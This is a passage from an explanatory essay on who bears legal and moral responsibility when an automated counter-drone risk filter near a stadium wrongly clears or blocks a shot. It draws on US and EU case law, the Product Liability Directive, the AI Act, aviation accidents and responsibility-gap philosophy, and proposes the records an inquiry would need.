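European human rights law puts more weight on how the state prepared. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot three IRA members who they believed were about to set off a bomb. None of the three had a detonator. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, but held the state responsible for how it had planned and controlled the operation. A court could similarly find that the state violated a spectator's right to life by supplying an old crowd count, even if the officer who trusted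 it did nothing wrong.

### Can victims sue the developer?

In the United States, the developer's main protection comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, so water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000. The Court held, five to four, that state law can't hold a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if the case meets three conditions.

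| Condition | What it could mean for a filter |
|---|---|
| The government approved reasonably precise specifications | Officials approved the casualty limit, the assumed chance of death and the source of the crowd count |
| The equipment conformed to them | The installed version used those values |
| The supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't | The developer disclosed that the crowd count could be out of date |

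The majority reasoned that juries would otherwise second-guess design choices that Congress had shielded from lawsuits, and that suppliers would charge the government more to cover the cost. It added the duty to warn so that suppliers would have no incentive to keep quiet about risks.

The Supreme Court also explained the limits of the defence. If the government buys an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A contract for software that "estimates expected casualties" would be similar, because it leaves the method to the developer. The defence also generally doesn't cover a feature of a stock helicopter that an official ordered by model number. Local police who choose a jammer from the government's list of authorised systems are buying in much the same way, and they aren't a federal buyer, so their supplier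 probably couldn't use the defence.

Justice William Brennan warned in dissent that approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. This is a serious problem for filters, because an official could approve 200 settings without realising that one assumes an empty car park. The developer would then argue that the government had approved that assumption.

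The makers of Aegis won for a different reason. The Ninth Circuit held that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force in wartime. It reasoned that Aegis may have been meant partly to protect American service members, but surely not to protect enemy forces or people associated with them. This reasoning doesn't fit a response-risk filter, whose purpose is to protect people who are not the target.

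The Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* made it harder for contractors to use a wartime setting as a defense against lawsuits. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the engineering company Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army blamed Fluor's lax supervision. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the bomb, sued the company. A lower court dismissed his claim, holding that state law can't apply to contractors taking part in combat activities under military command.

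The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six to three. It held that the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about, so working for the military in a war zone did not protect Fluor. The majority didn't mention *Koohi*, but its reasoning leaves less room for the protection that case gave contractors. The developer of a faulty military filter would now have a much better defence if it could show that the military itself had chosen the faulty feature. It could still argue that state law gave it no duty of care towards an enemy.

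In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito identified a problem with this outcome. In some states, each wrongdoer can be liable for the victim's entire loss, and the military is often immune. If the Army set a reckless threshold and the developer's crowd count was also faulty, the developer might have to pay for both mistakes. But barring such lawsuits would be worse, because the victim might then get nothing from either of them.

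Suing the developer will soon be easier in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date from 9 December in the original text. Rules from 1985 continue to apply to older products.

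Under the directive, victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence. Software counts as a product, so the filter is covered whether it is inside a laser or on a separate screen. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider all the circumstances, including whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and that description fits a filter almost exactly.

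The rules on evidence may help victims even more, because a bereaved family can't inspect a crowd model. Once the family has shown its claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the family has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

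The developer isn't liable if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A casualty limit written into law could therefore protect the developer, but one that the developer proposed and an authority merely accepted probably wouldn't. The developer also isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The developer can't escape liability for a defect that appeared after the sale if it came from an update under the developer's control or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

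A business that substantially changes the filter may itself become liable as a manufacturer. A change is generally substantial if it increases the danger in a way the developer did not foresee in the original risk assessment. A security company might meet this test by connecting the filter to a new kind of effector, but probably not by choosing a higher limit from a menu the developer supplied, since the developer should have foreseen that choice.

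Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The wedding photographer couldn't claim for a drone used only for work. The directive doesn't cover the police's own decision to fire, which is left to national law. Its articles contain no exclusion for military products, so the maker of an army's filter may be liable too. Secrecy could make such a case difficult, because courts must limit disclosure to what is proportionate and consider the need to protect confidential information.

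### A cleared shot is refused and the attack succeeds

Now suppose the filter clears the shot over the car park, but the officer thinks the pilot is probably a photographer and holds fire. The drone reaches the stands and its charge kills ten people.

The result is weak evidence of whether the officer decided reasonably. Even if most such alarms are false, a small chance of an attack can justify a shot over an empty car park. An inquiry should judge the refusal by what the officer knew at the time, including how often earlier alarms had been false. If operators have learned from hundreds of false alarms that the system is usually wrong, the authority that accepted its false-alarm rate and the commander who trained them share responsibility for the refusal.

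American victims would have little chance of winning a case against the government. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, held in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) that authorities violate the right to life if they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to particular people and fail to take reasonable steps. A high threat score on the officer's screen would be evidence that the authorities knew of the risk, but much weaker evidence if high scores were often false alarms.

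European aviation treats honest mistakes under a principle called "just culture". As defined in a 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents, this means that organisations don't punish frontline staff for actions or decisions that are reasonable for their training and experience, but don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The regulation also limits employers' ability to penalise staff on the basis of incident reports, because people who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes that others could learn from.

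The protection is incomplete, because national criminal law still applies. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an air traffic controller over an incident in which two airliners came too close but nobody was hurt. The regulation also does not cover a police officer at a stadium, but police forces could adopt the same principle.

An officer who fires after the filter clears the action can point to that clearance if something goes wrong, while one who refuses has only personal judgement as a defence. If a police force disciplines people only for departing from the system's advice, officers will stop refusing its suggestions, even bad ones. Just culture, the principle that people shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes, still allows punishment for gross negligence and doesn't prevent the state from paying compensation, though victims' families may feel that it excuses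 people too readily.

### A block is overridden and harm follows

An officer who overrides a block and hurts somebody is usually the easiest person to blame. Whether this is fair depends on what the screen showed and how reliable earlier blocks had been. If the screen showed "crowd in car park" and the officer fired without looking, the officer deserves much of the blame. If it showed only a red light, and 19 of the last 20 red lights had been false, the developer and the approving authority also have a lot to explain. A commander who knew that the unit routinely ignored blocks and did nothing about it should also be held accountable.

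Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive provides that a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so an officer's mistake doesn't protect the developer of a defective filter. Suppose the block appeared two seconds late and the officer overrode it without reading it. If the delay was a defect and helped to cause the death, the developer could owe the family the full amount. It could then try to recover part of the money from the police under national law. If the filter worked properly, the directive gives the family no claim against the developer.

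The Überlingen collision is the closest aviation example, because the Tupolev's crew went against correct advice from the collision-avoidance system. Courts in three countries heard cases about the collision and did not blame the crew alone in any of the main rulings.

In September 2007 a Swiss district court in Bülach convicted four managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, of negligent homicide. Three received suspended prison sentences and one a fine. The court acquitted four other employees. The German investigators had found that Skyguide's management tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Part of the system that warned controllers of conflicts had also been switched off for maintenance. The controller on duty never stood trial. A man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed him in 2004.

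A civil court in Konstanz, Germany, ruled in July 2006 that the German state was liable to the Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines. Controlling German airspace was the state's task, and the court found no valid agreement transferring it to a Swiss company. Germany appealed, and the parties settled before the higher court decided the legal questions. Spanish courts later held the makers of the collision-avoidance system liable to victims' families in a product liability case, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld this in 2015.

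In a stadium case, a court could, like the one in Bülach, look beyond the officer to a police chief who let one person watch two screens. Based on the Konstanz ruling, a state that lets a private company operate its counter-drone system may remain liable for the company's mistakes if it hasn't properly transferred the task.

### A block is obeyed and the attack succeeds

Suppose the camera that counts people in the car park fails. The filter blocks the shot because the count is missing, the officer does not override it, and the drone kills ten people in the stands.

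If the officer had no way to override the block, blaming the officer for obeying it makes no sense. The most scrutiny should go to the people who decided that a missing count should block a shot and that nobody could override it. They had time to think and probably had test results. If an override was available, the inquiry should consider whether the officer had time to use it and whether a commander had made officers afraid to use it.

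An American court would probably not hold the authority liable, because deciding how to treat missing data is another judgement about competing risks and the state has no general constitutional duty to stop the attacker. The developer could use the *Boyle* defence if the government had specified this veto in a military contract and the developer had warned of any dangers it knew about. The defence wouldn't apply if a programming error had caused the block.

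The new European directive is harder to apply here. The developer could argue that the filter exists to prevent harm from the police response, not from the drone, and that it did so. But a court must also consider how other products used with the filter could foreseeably affect it, and the safety that people are entitled to expect. Spectators could reasonably expect a counter-drone system not to disable itself because one camera has failed. The attacker's crime wouldn't reduce the developer's liability if the court found a defect.

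The families would still have to show that the defect caused the deaths. If the blocked effector was a jammer and the drone was following a pre-programmed route, jamming might not have stopped it. To determine what would have happened without the block, the court would need a record of the drone's behaviour and of every effector available at the time.

People will naturally blame the attacker for deaths after a false block, and the police for deaths after a bad shot. An authority that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to set its thresholds too strictly. The Pentagon counters that incentive by requiring officials who delay or refuse approval to record a "risk of inaction", but the requirement doesn't apply to those who choose how often a filter blocks.

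### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, but it doesn't apply to most military filters. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, the Act excludes systems insofar as they are used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public or a private body. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives reasons for excluding military uses, including the EU treaties and the fact that defence policy is subject to public international law.

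The word "exclusively" matters because the same filter could be sold to an army and a police force. The Act would not cover the army's use but could cover the police's. German soldiers helping state police protect a stadium are a difficult case because they are a military force doing a public security job.

Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs. They must also design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign this supervision to people with the necessary training and authority. A block that nobody can override would be hard to reconcile with these requirements unless the developer could show that an override would make the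 system more dangerous.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Whether they will cover a police filter is also doubtful. The Act's high-risk list includes law enforcement uses such as judging the reliability of evidence or predicting whether somebody will offend, but not choosing how to stop a drone. The list also includes critical infrastructure, but that entry covers things such as road traffic and the supply of water and electricity, not stadiums. The Act's strictest duties might therefore not apply to a filter that a police force buys to decide whether to bring down a drone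 near a crowd.

Software that suggests reroutes to air traffic controllers has a clearer regulatory path. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, while aviation authorities keep control of approval and enforcement. The European Union's July amendment also lets member states allow real-world tests of such systems before those rules are complete. For now, the Product Liability Directive offers victims more than the AI Act does, because it applies from next week, whether or not a filter is on a list.

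### Can responsibility disappear?

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias reasons that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A program that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility can't cover them.

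Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If the programmers warned that the weapon might choose the wrong target, it would be unfair to blame them when it does. It would also be unfair to blame a commander who couldn't control the choice, and punishing a machine would be meaningless. Sparrow thinks fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

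Madeleine Clare Elish addresses nearly the opposite problem, in which the wrong person is blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers.

The main reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people make choices long before a machine acts. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argues that commanders and political leaders share responsibility because they decide when to use a weapon and under what constraints. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people can assign responsibility while they develop a technology.

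A wrongly set threshold shows where each argument applies. Suppose the authority approves a limit of 0.001 expected deaths, but a technician enters 0.01. The drone is 110 m from the stands, and a shot would cause 0.0012 expected deaths. The filter should block the shot, but because of the wrong limit it shows a green light. The officer fires, and the falling wreckage kills a spectator.

There is no responsibility gap in this case. The technician typed the wrong number, a supervisor should have checked it, and the developer could have built software that rejected any value other than the approved one. Elish's warning still applies. The officer couldn't have detected the mistake from a green light, but the public will see a police officer who shot down a drone beside a packed stadium and may never hear of the technician.

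Responsibility is harder to assign if the technician enters 0.001 correctly but the developer lowers the assumed chance of death from 0.1 to 0.01 after new crash tests. The same shot, which the filter would have blocked the day before, now scores 0.00012 and passes, although the authority never changed its limit. If the old figure turns out to be right, the developer and the authority can each blame the other. Matthias's explanation doesn't apply, because the software has learned nothing. The gap exists because nobody had the job of approving the limit and the assumption together. The authority could close it by giving somebody that job, which supports Johnson.

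Matthias's argument is more convincing if the software sets its own limit. Suppose the developer programs the filter to adjust its limit until operators override fewer than 5% of its blocks. After several months of overrides by impatient operators, the limit has risen from 0.001 to 0.01. Nobody chose that figure, and perhaps nobody noticed it. But someone chose to let operators' habits change a safety limit, and someone approved the design. It is fair to make them explain themselves and pay compensation. Punishing them as if they had deliberately chosen 0.01 would be harsher than they deserve, so part of the responsibility gap remains.

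For a risk-scoring filter, that remaining part is largely avoidable, because the authority can forbid the software to change its own limits. Crumple zones are the more practical danger, because they can arise even without learning software if an inquiry looks only at the person who pressed the button. Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator, however. The captain of the Sukhoi demonstration flight chose on his own to switch off a correct terrain warning.

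### The record an inquiry would need

To get beyond the officer, investigators need evidence about everyone else's decisions. For the mistyped threshold, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Drone 110 m from the stands, 50 m up, flying at 20 m/s; crowd count 4 seconds old | Whether the filter had correct and recent data |
| Software version | Version, installation date and a list of changes since approval | Whether the authority had approved this version |
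| Score | 0.0012 expected deaths, with the assumed chance of death | Whether the calculation was right |
| Threshold | 0.01 in use, 0.001 approved, with the names of the people who approved and entered it | Who made the mistake and who should have caught it |
| Operator's view | Saved image of the screen, showing a green light and no reason | Whether the officer could have noticed the error |
| Time available | 5.5 seconds until the drone reached the stands | Whether a second check was realistic |
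| Reason for any override | None, because the officer followed the clearance | Whether the officer departed from the advice, and on what evidence |

The entry on the threshold is the most likely to be missing, because a system can log a threshold without logging who chose it. It is also the most useful entry for assigning responsibility. Without it, investigators would find that the filter had cleared a shot scoring 0.0012 under a threshold of 0.01, and the filter would appear to have worked correctly.

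The same record could help settle the legal questions by showing whether a supplier delivered the version the government approved, which matters under *Boyle*, and whether an official made a policy choice or a typing error. Developers selling in the EU have a further reason to keep their part of the record, because a court will presume a defect if they fail to disclose relevant evidence they hold.

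How long to keep the record depends on how late a claim can arrive. The six years in the American police rule would be too short for the EU directive, which generally gives victims three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, up to a limit of ten years after the product reached the market. The limit is 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The AI Act's minimum for automatic logs is only six months, so a developer could comply and still delete the evidence before a victim's family makes a claim.

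The police and the developer both have an interest in what the record shows, so an independent body should hold a copy that neither can alter. The system should also save a record when nobody fires. The American rule requires a 48-hour report only for actions against a drone, so it doesn't cover an officer who refuses a shot the system cleared or holds fire because the system blocked one. If the drone then reaches the stands, the inquiry will need the same seven items.
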